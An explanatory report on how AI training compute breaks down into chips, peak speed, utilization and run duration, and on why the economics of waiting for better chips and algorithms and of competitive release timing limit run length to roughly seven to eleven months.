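# How far longer runs and higher chip utilization can raise AI training compute

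## What training compute is made of, and which parts have a ceiling

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training a large language model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, its parameters, until it predicts text well. Each adjustment takes operations, so the totals get very large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models and the resources used to train them, estimates about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 and about 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra of late 2023.

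Researchers track training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be better. Epoch AI attributes roughly two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 to greater scale. Lawmakers care about training compute too. *Training compute thresholds*, a report prepared for the EU AI Act, examines cumulative compute as a proxy for what a general-purpose model can do. The compute used in frontier runs, which are among the largest by compute when their models come out, has grown about fourfold a year since 2018. How long that growth can last depends partly on what makes up training compute, because some of the components have limits.

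### Two ways to count

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two methods in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. One counts the operations the model performs during training. Each connection in the network takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, every time an example passes through. Calculating the corrections afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six. For a language model, the rule of thumb is therefore six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word.

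The other method starts from the machines:

C = N × P × U × T

Here C is training compute, N the number of chips, P the peak speed of each chip, U the overall utilization, and T the duration of the run in seconds.

The chips are graphics processors (GPUs) or similar designs such as Google's TPUs, and a large run uses thousands of them at once to train one model. A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second, written FLOP/s, that its maker states for it. This depends on the number format, since chips process shorter numbers faster. NVIDIA gives its H100 chip a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. NVIDIA's product page also lists 1,979 trillion for BF16, but with an asterisk. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, the asterisk means "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips zeros,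 and speeds are half as high without it. Ordinary training does not use that mode, so using 1,979 trillion as P for a BF16 run would make the chips' utilization appear half as high as it was.

Utilization has two parts. The first is model FLOP utilization, or MFU. While training is running, it is the number of operations per second that the model's mathematics requires, divided by the chips' peak speed. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) describes the usual calculation, which goes back to Google's PaLM model. It divides the number of tokens the chips process per second by the number they could process at peak speed. For each token, it counts the six operations per parameter plus a smaller number for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the text.

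That definition counts only the computation that training requires. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later, which keeps the chips busy without advancing the training. *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites a run on 6,144 TPUs with a hardware utilization of 57.8 percent, including this repeated work, and an MFU of 46.2 percent. C matches the count from the model's side only if the identity uses MFU.

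The other part of utilization is productive time, the share of the run's duration spent on training steps that the developer keeps. Failures, restarts and repeated steps take up the rest. Overall utilization is MFU multiplied by productive time. It is always well below 1, mostly because chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large runs at 30 to 50 percent.

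The remaining term is duration, the calendar time from the start of the run to its end, including interruptions. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* also records training time as wall-clock time. T includes interruptions because U already accounts for them through productive time, so subtracting them from T as well would count the same loss twice.

### Llama 3.1 405B as a worked case

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is an old model, but Meta published every figure in the identity except the run's total duration, so one can solve for that. Meta's Llama Team reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that pre-training, the long main stage in which a model learns from raw text, used 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule of thumb gives the same total: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵.

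Now the hardware side. The team used up to 16,384 H100s, with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each. MFU lay between 38 and 43 percent depending on the stage, the best value coming from a stage on only 8,192 chips. Meta's speeds per chip, 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s, fit those percentages only if the peak is 989 trillion, so Meta evidently used the figure without sparsity. Productive time was above 90 percent. Taking 0.40 for MFU and 0.90 for productive time gives an overall utilization of 0.36. Solving the identity for duration:

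T = 3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,384 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.36) ≈ 6.5 million seconds, or about 75 days.

Meta also published the chip-hours, which allow a separate check. The model card for the family, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. Spread over 16,384 chips, that is 1,882 hours each, or 78 days. The chip-hours imply a utilization of 0.35, compared with the 0.36 assumed above.

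The match is close, though perhaps partly by chance. Some of the training ran on half the chips, which would stretch the calendar time beyond 78 days. Meta does not break the hours down, so they may include idle time or later fine-tuning. The rule of thumb also leaves out attention. NVIDIA's count of the operations in this same model is about 9 percent higher, which would raise the estimate from 75 days to 82. The 54 days mentioned in the paper cover only the part of the run for which Meta counted interruptions. An error of about ten percent doesn't matter here, because the dispute is over factors of two or more.

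### How fast each factor has grown

When several numbers multiply together, so do their growth rates. If a developer doubles its chips and also trains for one and a half times as long, compute triples. The percentages do not simply add, and this makes it awkward to say how much of the growth came from which factor. Logarithms get around the problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Writing g for the multiple by which each quantity grows in a year:

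log g(C) = log g(N) + log g(P) + log g(U) + log g(T)

Each factor's share of the growth is then its own logarithm divided by the sum.

Epoch AI did this for 63 frontier models published since 2018. Starting from its database of notable models, it excluded those fine-tuned from existing models, then kept only those in the top ten by training compute at their release. For each factor, it fitted an exponential trend to the models whose developers had disclosed the relevant detail, and it resampled the models 500 times to see how much the result varied.

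| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 41% |
| Run duration | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

The shares come from the logarithms of the middle column and add to slightly over 100% because of rounding. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth, more than faster chips do.

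The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate of growth in training compute is higher, at 4.17x a year, with a range of 3.74x to 4.62x. The gap comes from missing data, because developers disclose different things and each trend is therefore based on a somewhat different set of models. For models with data on all three factors, the product grew 4.27x a year, in line with the direct estimate. Duration's share falls to 30 percent when measured against the direct estimate instead of the three combined. "About a third" is a fair description, but the share isn't reliable to two digits.

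Utilization is missing from the table. Only 22 of the models had a utilization estimate, and among those it rose about 1.1x a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.0x (no growth) to 1.2x. Epoch AI calculated that this increase would account for 7 percent of the growth in compute, and left it out because the sample was small and the effect slight. That seems right, though it means the trend in one of the four factors is close to unknown.

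The other results hold up reasonably well under different choices. Using the top five or top fifteen models instead of the top ten makes no statistically significant difference, although in the top five the number of chips accounts for nearly half the growth. Starting in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4x to 1.6x. Chip speed jumps with each new generation of hardware, so a smooth curve suits it less naturally than the other factors, but a stepped trend gave much the same annual rate. Epoch AI assigned each model the peak speed for the number format it used. A developer that moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers therefore appears to have faster chips, even if part of the gain came from shorter numbers.

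### Why the factors differ

In the table, the number of chips and the duration of runs grow at similar rates, 1.69x and 1.53x a year, but only the growth in chips could plausibly continue for ten years after Llama 3.1 405B. It would take the count from 16,384 to about three million. That is a very large order, but by the figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Ten years of growth in duration would take a 75-day run to more than fourteen years, which is longer than the decade itself.

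Longer training runs can raise compute only by a limited multiple, because run length has a ceiling. The ceiling is economic rather than physical. If a run is too long, a developer that starts later with better chips and algorithms will finish ahead. If run length grows 1.53x a year, it will go from 75 days to nine months in about three years. Epoch AI thinks that lengthening runs beyond roughly nine months isn't worthwhile.

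Utilization also has a ceiling, since by definition it cannot exceed 1. Even a perfect cluster, with every chip running at its rated speed every second and no failures, would deliver only 2.8 times as much compute as the same cluster at Llama's utilization of 0.36. The limit engineers can reach in practice must be lower.

A factor with a ceiling can still add a lot of compute while it is rising. Doubling utilization raises compute exactly as much as doubling the number of chips, and probably costs far less, but a developer gets that doubling only once. When a factor reaches its ceiling, its yearly multiple drops to 1.0x and it stops contributing to the growth of compute. Without duration's 1.53x, the other two factors in the table would raise compute 2.4x a year, compared with 3.6x for all three.

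The number of chips has no comparable limit. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* traces the largest well-documented runs from 800 GPUs in 2016 to Llama's 16,384 in 2024. Factories, power supplies and budgets restrict how many chips a developer can have in a given year, but those limits rise as people build and spend more. Peak speed per chip can also keep rising with each generation. Shorter number formats are a partial exception, since only so many bits can be removed from a number. Physics must eventually limit both factors, but those limits can't be calculated from the identity.

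These two factors are also the ones a developer buys. N × P is the cluster's combined peak speed. It equals hardware spending multiplied by price-performance, which is the computing speed a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves about 1.35x a year.

### The argument in steps

Epoch AI concludes that if training runs stop getting longer, compute could grow more slowly after 2027, unless developers respond by adding chips faster. The same argument can be extended to utilization.

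1. Run duration has a ceiling. Beyond some length, a developer does better to start later with better chips and algorithms.
2. Overall utilization has a ceiling. It cannot pass 100 percent, and in practice it has to stop well short.
3. The room left under both ceilings together is only a few-fold, while frontier compute has been growing about fourfold a year.
4. Training compute is the product of chips, peak speed, utilization and duration, with nothing left over.
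5. So once developers have used up the room in duration and utilization, further growth must rest almost entirely on more chips and more money.

Step 4 is true by definition, and step 5 follows if the first three steps hold. Those three are empirical claims and could be wrong in different ways. The duration ceiling might be much higher than nine months, or it might shift as conditions change. Step 3 is the most open to error because it depends on numbers for both ceilings and for current practice. If the remaining room for growth were thirtyfold instead of threefold, the argument would still be valid but would not matter for years.

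The wording of step 5 also obscures the role of better hardware. Chips get faster per dollar even when budgets stay flat, so part of the later growth would not require more spending. Whether "almost entirely" is accurate depends on how much of the growth comes from these price-performance gains.

The argument also covers only training compute, so the identity leaves out algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI's central estimate is that this requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, with a range from a half to a sixth. Researchers who want to count both kinds of gain use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. Effective compute can keep rising even when all four factors in the identity stay constant.

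## How waiting for better chips and algorithms limits the length of a run

A developer that wants a finished model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to work, but starting later lets the developer buy better chips for the same money and use better algorithms. The best starting date balances these advantages and, because the end date is fixed, also determines the best length for the run.

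Astronomers studied when to wait for faster computers long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (December 1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked when a research group should put off buying a computer. Assuming that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, they found that a calculation that would take less than 26 months on current machines should start at once. A longer one finishes sooner if the group waits until it can buy a machine that does the job in 26 months. If a job would take 41.2 months today, waiting a year lets the group finish more than three months earlier. *Simulations* (2012), a physics text, makes the same argument under the heading "When not to compute", but adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

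*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to AI. The nine-month ceiling comes from its waiting model.

### The basic model

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and must finish by a deadline D. It buys all its chips on the starting date S and uses them until D, so the run's duration is T = D − S. Let H(S) be the price-performance of chips on the starting date. Over the whole run, each dollar yields

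F = H(S) × (D − S)

A later S raises the first term and lowers the second. Now suppose that price-performance grows smoothly at a continuous rate g, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. Chips that improve 1.35x a year have g = ln 1.35 = 0.30. Differentiating F with respect to S gives

dF/dS = H(S) × [g × (D − S) − 1]

This is zero when g × (D − S) = 1, so the best duration is

T = 1/g

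Waiting one more day loses a day of work but makes all the remaining days slightly more productive. The improvement outweighs the lost day only if the remaining time is longer than 1/g. The formula therefore depends only on the rate of improvement, g, and not on the size of the budget, the date of the deadline or the current speed of chips.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, which gives an annual growth rate g of 0.281 and a best run length of 3.6 years. If the deadline is six years away and one unit of compute is what today's chips would do in a year, starting now yields 6.0 units. Waiting about 2.4 years and then training for 3.6 yields 7.1 units, or 18 percent more. Waiting five years leaves only one year of training and yields 4.1 units.

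Llama 3.1 405B took about 75 days to train, so the 3.6-year limit set by better chips alone would still let developers train for much longer. The limit becomes short enough to constrain them only if something else also improves over time.

### Adding algorithms and budgets

Algorithms improve too, and a developer that waits can use the newer ones. The quantity to maximise is then effective compute per dollar, which grows at rate h + a, where h is the growth rate of price-performance and a is the rate of algorithmic progress. The same derivation gives a best duration of 1/(h + a).

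For a, the rate of algorithmic progress, Sevilla and colleagues used a 2020 result by Hernandez and Brown, who found a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of image recognition over seven years, or a rate of 0.541 a year. Together with the rate of 0.281 for chips, this gives a best run length of 1.2 years. Sevilla and colleagues based their main conclusion on this figure: runs would probably last less than 14 to 15 months.

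Developers' training budgets have also been growing, at a rate b of 1.03 (about 2.8x a year) in the 2022 figures. If a developer has to buy everything on the first day, waiting gives it more to spend, so b is added to the other growth rates. The best run length is 9.1 months if chips improve and budgets grow but algorithms stay the same. If algorithms improve too, it falls to 6.5 months, since 1/(0.281 + 0.541 + 1.03) is 0.54 years. Some passages of the report still give 2.5 or 3 months for this last case, figures that predate a 2023 correction.

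However, a developer doesn't have to buy all its chips on the first day. It can save the state of a run and resume it on a bigger cluster. Sevilla and colleagues call this hardware swapping, though in their equations the developer keeps its old chips and spends new money on additional ones. A growing budget then gives no reason to delay, because money that arrives in month five buys chips in month five whether training began in month one or month three. The rate b cancels out of the derivative, and the best run length goes back to 1/h, or 3.6 years.

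For almost four years the report had no result for the case closest to actual practice, in which chips and algorithms improve, budgets grow, and the developer adds chips during the run. Epoch AI published one in May 2026 and credited Sebastian DeLorenzo with developing it. At the 2022 rates, the best run lasts 10.2 months. Without growing budgets it lasts 1.2 years, so budget growth again shortens the best run, even though the developer can add chips.

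The reason is that the developer in this model chooses its algorithms on the first day and keeps them. Consider what one day's delay does. It costs a day of work by the first batch of chips. In return, that first batch is slightly better, and so are the algorithms for everything the run will ever compute, including the work of chips that arrive months later. At the best starting date, the cost equals the gains:

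1 = h × T + a × W

W stands for the total compute of the run, measured in years of work by the first batch of chips. With a constant budget, no further chips arrive, W equals T, and the formula reduces to T = 1/(h + a). With a growing budget, W is larger than T:

W = T + b × (e^(kT) − 1 − kT) ÷ k², where k = h + b

When a larger share of the compute arrives late, there is more to gain from starting with better algorithms, so the best run is shorter. Epoch AI uses the same equation with the terms arranged differently. It has to be solved numerically. By 10.2 months, the growing cluster has done as much work as its first batch of chips would do in about 17 months.

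| What improves with time | Does the developer add chips during the run? | Best run at 2022 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makes no difference | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | Makes no difference | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | No | 6.5 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |

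The model leaves out the cost of electricity. A reader commenting on *The longest training run* argues that this omission hardly affects the best run length. Power bills reduce the compute a budget buys, but if the energy efficiency of chips improves about as fast as their price-performance, the best starting date stays roughly the same.

### Newer rates, and the one that matters most

Epoch AI redid the calculation in 2025 for the case of chips and algorithms. It used its estimates of 3x a year for algorithms, this time drawn from language models, and 1.35x for price-performance:

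T = 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1/(1.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Carrying the uncertainty in both rates through the formula gave a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Algorithms supply nearly four-fifths of the combined rate, so errors in the chip figure have little effect on the best run length. Epoch AI has since measured the price-performance of the chips that buyers bought, and found growth of 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. Using 1.49x instead of 1.35x shortens the best run from 8.6 months to 8.0. Errors in the algorithmic rate have a much larger effect. The best run lasts about 12 months if algorithms improve 2x a year, and about 5.7 months if they improve 6x.

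This is also the rate that researchers know least well. One estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), based on 231 language models, is that the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every 8.4 months. That is 2.7x a year, close to Epoch AI's 3x. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4x, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into a single scale of capability, estimates 6x, or 9x among the models with the best algorithms. The highest figure is 10x a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay in a newsletter for its staff's own opinions. That figure includes the later stages of training and has an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x. The essay calls the evidence "pretty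 shoddy".

The rate could also be lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 91 percent of the efficiency gains at the largest scale it considers to two changes. One was the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. The other was a new recipe for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes help more in larger runs. So some of the apparent yearly progress in algorithms may have come from using the same algorithms at greater scale, and a developer with a fixed budget can't get that part by waiting. By the essay's estimate, the paper's results amount to a rate of 2.2x a year.

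| Algorithmic progress per year | Where the rate comes from | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | Low end of Epoch AI's 2025 range | 12.1 months |
| 2.2x | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 10.9 months |
| 3x | Epoch AI's 2025 central estimate | 8.6 months |
| 4x | Amodei's guess | 7.1 months |
| 6x | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 5.7 months |
| 10x | Best guess in Epoch AI's essay | 4.6 months |

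Apart from the 8.6 months, the lengths in the table are calculations that use the same formula and hold price-performance at 1.35x. They all fall between about four months and a year. They vary less than the rates do because the formula depends on the logarithm of the rate, so a fivefold difference in yearly progress changes the length by a factor of only 2.6.

Growing budgets shorten the run further. Epoch AI left budget growth out in 2025 because developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run. According to the 2022 analysis, adding chips this way would make budgets irrelevant only if algorithms didn't improve. The May 2026 equation applies when they do. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that training budgets grow 2.4x a year. Solving the equation with that figure and the two 2025 rates gives 0.572 years, or about 6.9 months, which is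 a calculation made for this report and not a published estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs now grow 3.5x a year, which would lower the result to 6.4 months.

About seven months therefore looks like a better central estimate than nine, at least for a developer that uses the same algorithms throughout the run.

### How much a longer run gains

The difference between seven and nine months matters less than it might seem, because the optimum is very flat. With a fixed deadline and budget, a run that lasts x times the best length produces

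x × e^(1 − x)

of the maximum effective compute. For a run twice as long as the best one, this comes to 74 percent. A run half as long gets 82 percent. At the 2025 rates for chips and algorithms, any length between 6 and 12 months comes within about 6 percent of the maximum.

The next table compares runs that end on the same day and cost the same, with a three-month run set to 1. Raw compute is training compute before any adjustment for algorithms.

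| Run duration | Raw compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 8.6 months | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 17.2 months | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 24 months | 4.7 | 0.7 |

In the identity C = N × P × U × T, lengthening a run from 3 months to 8.6 raises T 2.9-fold. Raw compute rises only 2.5-fold, because the developer has to buy its chips 5.6 months earlier, which lowers N × P by 13 percent for the same money. The algorithms are also 5.6 months older, which reduces effective compute by another 40 percent. The net gain in effective compute is about 1.5x.

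Alternatively, the developer could keep the same starting date and extend the run. Raw compute then rises by the full 2.9x, since the chips are the same. But the model comes out 5.6 months later, by which time a rival could have finished a three-month run with newer chips and algorithms. The advantage over that rival is again 1.5x.

Longer runs thus increase the number of operations much more than they improve the model. At these rates, raw compute keeps rising until a run lasts 3.3 years, well past the point where effective compute peaks. A run of about 19 months has more than four times the raw compute of a three-month run but no more effective compute. A developer could train for a year and lose little, but it would gain nothing over a nine-month run that ended on the same day, and it would tie up its chips for three more months.

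### Progress that comes in jumps

This reasoning assumes that chips and algorithms improve steadily. But *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* points out that new chips appear only every one to two years. Most runs are shorter than that, and a developer that delays by two months will usually find the same chips on sale. The paper also tested the model on past runs and found that developers had not chosen their lengths this way.

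Epoch AI estimates from sales figures that the performance buyers got per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation replaced earlier chips.

When chips improve in jumps, the developer has a simpler choice between starting now and waiting for the next generation. If the new chip offers m times the performance per dollar, waiting yields more compute as long as more than 1/m of the time to the deadline is left when the chip arrives. In late 2025, NVIDIA's GB300 offered 2.33 times the performance per dollar of the H100. With a deadline a year away, a developer choosing between the two would have gotten more compute by waiting for the GB300 if it was due within about 6.8 months. If no new chip is due before the deadline, only algorithms improve with waiting. If they improve 3x a year, the best run length is 1/ln 3 years,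 or 10.9 months.

Jumps in hardware therefore shift the answer by a few months, as Sevilla and colleagues expected. Algorithms are a more serious problem because they account for most of the rate. If most of the gains came from two changes, few years match the average rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates from the same research that, without the gains that depend on scale, algorithms improved by a factor of 2.6 over the eleven years to 2023, or a rate of 0.09 a year. With only that and better chips to wait for, the best run would last about two and a half years. This is an extreme case, because the underlying experiments largely leave out better data and the later stages of training. But a developer in a lull between breakthroughs may have much less reason to wait than the average suggests.

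Nobody knows in advance how long a lull will last. Sevilla and colleagues treat uncertainty as a reason for shorter runs, borrowing from portfolio theory the idea that investors who can't foresee the future should avoid locking up capital for long. That seems reasonable for a developer that has already started, since a shorter run lets it change course sooner. It is less clear that uncertainty should make a developer start later, because the progress it is waiting for may not arrive.

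### Whether the deadline matters

The assumption of a fixed deadline matters little, even though developers rarely have a date after which a model is worthless. Aiming for a fixed amount of compute doesn't justify a run longer than 1/g either. Gottbrath and colleagues fixed the size of the calculation and looked for the earliest finish, and their best run also lasted 1/g (their 26 months is 18 months divided by ln 2). A developer that wants a certain amount of effective compute as soon as possible should likewise start once the work would take 1/g. If the work would take less than that today, the developer should start today, and its run will be shorter than 1/g.

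Sevilla and colleagues also defend the assumption by pointing out that many developers start runs at different times. In any quarter, the developer that releases the model with the most compute will be the one whose run came closest to the best length, even if nobody planned it. This argument works if the developers have similar budgets. A company with five times as much money as its rivals can train for two years, keep only a fraction of the possible effective compute, and still release the model with the most.

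Sevilla later conceded, in a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, that developers instead mostly weigh the improvement they see as training continues against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected an upper bound of about a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. Eagerness to release early can only shorten runs, so it is consistent with an upper bound.

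### Buying chips and renting them

The waiting model counts the full price of the chips as the cost of one training run, as if they were worthless when it ended. But the developer still owns them and can use them for the next run, for experiments or for serving customers. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* therefore counts only the value the chips lose during the run, at a rate of about 28 percent a year. A three-month run then costs about 8 percent of the chips' starting value.

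If a developer pays only for the time it uses the chips, twice as many chips for half as long cost the same and do the same number of operations. The compute that a dollar buys therefore no longer depends on the factor (D − S), only on H(S), which is highest when S is as late as possible.

Renting works the same way. A developer who can afford 8,000 chip-months could rent 1,000 chips for eight months or 8,000 chips for one. The one-month run can start seven months later and still finish at the same time. If rents fall in line with price-performance, the same money then buys 1.2 times the raw compute, or about 2.3 times the effective compute if algorithms improve 3x a year. By this logic, the developer should rent even more chips for even less time, and the optimal run length shrinks toward zero.

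Developers cannot split training across an unlimited number of chips, because at some point additional chips contribute very little. They also cannot rent an unlimited number for a few weeks. Sevilla and colleagues therefore say that their model does not apply to a rented run that needs only a small fraction of the available capacity. For example, the nine-month figure is irrelevant to a university group that fine-tunes a model for a weekend.

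Frontier runs need a large fraction of the capacity, and their developers rent it on terms that look more like buying. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that most contracts last at least six months. AI labs dominate the four- to five-year contracts, each covering a cluster of perhaps 24,000 to 48,000 or more of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed commitments of at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. Some large deals are easier to leave. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing describing an agreement under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, but either company can end it on 90 days' notice.

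Chip rents haven't always fallen over time. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour to $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis' index. A developer that waited those five months got 28 percent fewer chip-hours for its money. With algorithms improving 3x a year, it would still have gotten about 14 percent more effective compute than if it hadn't waited, but it risked finding nothing to rent, since on-demand capacity had sold out. In November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply and falling rents.

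A developer that owns a large fleet of chips, or holds one on a long contract, can use many chips for a short time, much as a renter would. Epoch AI found that in all three cases it examined, most spending on compute for research and development went to something other than the final training runs of released models. Such a developer can move chips from experiments to a big run, finish it quickly and move them back. This favours short runs on many chips until the run takes up the whole fleet. After that, only more time or new deliveries can add compute. If no deliveries are due, the only reason to wait is for better algorithms, which limits the run to about 11 months.

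## How rivals, upgrades during training and faster research change the limit

The waiting model limits a run to roughly seven to eleven months if the release date is fixed, the developer uses the first day's algorithms throughout, and research continues at its recent pace. In practice, developers choose release dates with rivals in mind and can change a model while it trains. By 2026, AI systems were also doing a growing share of the research that improves algorithms. Competition and faster research make the best run shorter, while upgrades during training make it longer.

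### What a late release costs

A toy model shows how the trade-off that Sevilla described, between further improvement and an earlier release, sets the length of a run. Suppose a developer has a fixed cluster, starts today and releases the model as soon as the run ends, after T years. Its value is

V = T^q × e^(−rT)

The exponent q measures what extra training is worth. If doubling the length of the run makes the model 41 percent more valuable, q is 0.5. The rate r measures the cost of delay. If the model loses half its value with every six months, r is ln 2 ÷ 0.5, or 1.39 a year. Value peaks when one more day of training adds exactly as much as one more day of delay takes away, which happens at

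T = q/r

With these numbers the best run lasts 4.3 months. The next table gives the result for other values, all of them chosen for illustration.

| Gain in value from doubling the run | Value halves every 3 months | Value halves every 6 months | Value halves every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (q = 0.25) | 1.1 months | 2.2 months | 4.3 months |
| 41% (q = 0.5) | 2.2 months | 4.3 months | 8.7 months |
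| 100% (q = 1) | 4.3 months | 8.7 months | 17.3 months |

The largest values in the table don't apply, because a developer that loses so little by being late shouldn't start today. Delaying the start lowers the model's value at rate r but raises it at rate q × g, where g is the combined rate at which chips and algorithms improve. If r is larger than q × g, the developer should start at once and train for q/r, which is less than 1/g. If r is smaller, it should wait and then train for 1/g, or 8.6 months at the 2025 rates. So competition can make the best run much shorter than the waiting model's limit, but not longer.

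How far below depends on the rivals. Suppose customers care only about how a model compares with the best one available. If the best one improves only because chips and algorithms do, r equals q × g and competition doesn't change the best run length. But rivals' budgets are also growing, and training compute at the frontier has grown 4.17x a year. With algorithms improving 3x a year, effective compute there grows about 12.5x a year. For a developer judged against that standard, the best run length is a little under five months, whatever the value of q. Lost contracts and publicity would shorten it further.

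Large AI developers now release flagship models much more often than they did in 2023. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted flagship models from seven large developers and found an average gap of 38 days in 2023, 29 days in 2024 and 14 days in 2025. In the first half of 2026, they released 23 more, or one every eight days. At that pace, about eleven other flagship models come out during a three-month delay.

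Individual developers have also sped up. Anthropic released a model every 46 days on average in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half up to late September, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Three successive versions of its Opus model came out 57 and 60 days apart. These gaps are evidence about r but only weak evidence about T, because a developer can train several models at once or base several releases on the same training run.

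Data on how quickly users move on are harder to interpret. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them*, reports figures from Vercel, which hosts web applications. They put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. Using six weeks as the halving time in the toy model, with q at 0.5, gives a best run length of one month. That is surely too short, because many users who leave an old model switch to its developer's next one, and a model that comes out late may still have its own six-week half-life. The figures do show that few users stay with an old model out of habit.

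Developers' remarks fit Sevilla's account better than they fit the waiting model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that all the labs were speeding up their releases, though he attributed part of the latest rush to people returning from summer holidays. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) relays the remark from CNBC, along with a business professor's view that developers are competing for customers' budgets. In 2023, people connected with EleutherAI, an open research group, said that future chips and algorithms were too unpredictable for researchers to plan runs around.

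The penalty for delay can also fall. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, saw something like a pause at the frontier in August 2026, with the White House planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release. If all developers slow down together, r falls and longer runs make more sense. A fixed vetting period leaves T = q/r unchanged, because it lowers the value of every model by the same proportion, however long its run. The lull ended in early September, when Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models within three days.

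### Changing a model while it trains

A developer that resumes a saved run on more chips can also switch to a new training method or even a larger network. The waiting model leaves out this option.

Suppose instead that every improvement could go straight into a run already under way, so that each operation counted at the quality of the algorithms in use that day. A developer would then have no reason to wait for algorithms, only for better chips to start with. Setting the cost of a day's delay equal to that gain gives

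T = ln(1 + a/h) ÷ a

where a is again the rate of algorithmic progress and h the rate for price-performance. At the 2025 rates, the best run lasts 1.4 years, or about 17 months, roughly twice the 8.6 months for a run that keeps its original algorithms. A growing budget doesn't shorten it, provided the developer adds chips as the money arrives.

Seventeen months is an upper estimate, because it assumes that an improvement helps a half-trained model as much as it helps a new one. OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, is an old but well-documented test of that assumption. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. Only 180 of those days were active training, since the team often restarted or went back to an earlier version. The run used 770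 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP.

About every two weeks while OpenAI Five was training, the researchers changed the network or the rewards, taught the system more of the game's mechanics, or had to adapt it to a new version of the game. Instead of restarting training each time, they used a set of methods they called surgery. In the simplest case, surgery converted the old network into one of a different size that chose the same actions in the same situations, and training continued from there. They used surgery more than twenty times. One of the version changes came eight days before OpenAI Five beat the world champions.

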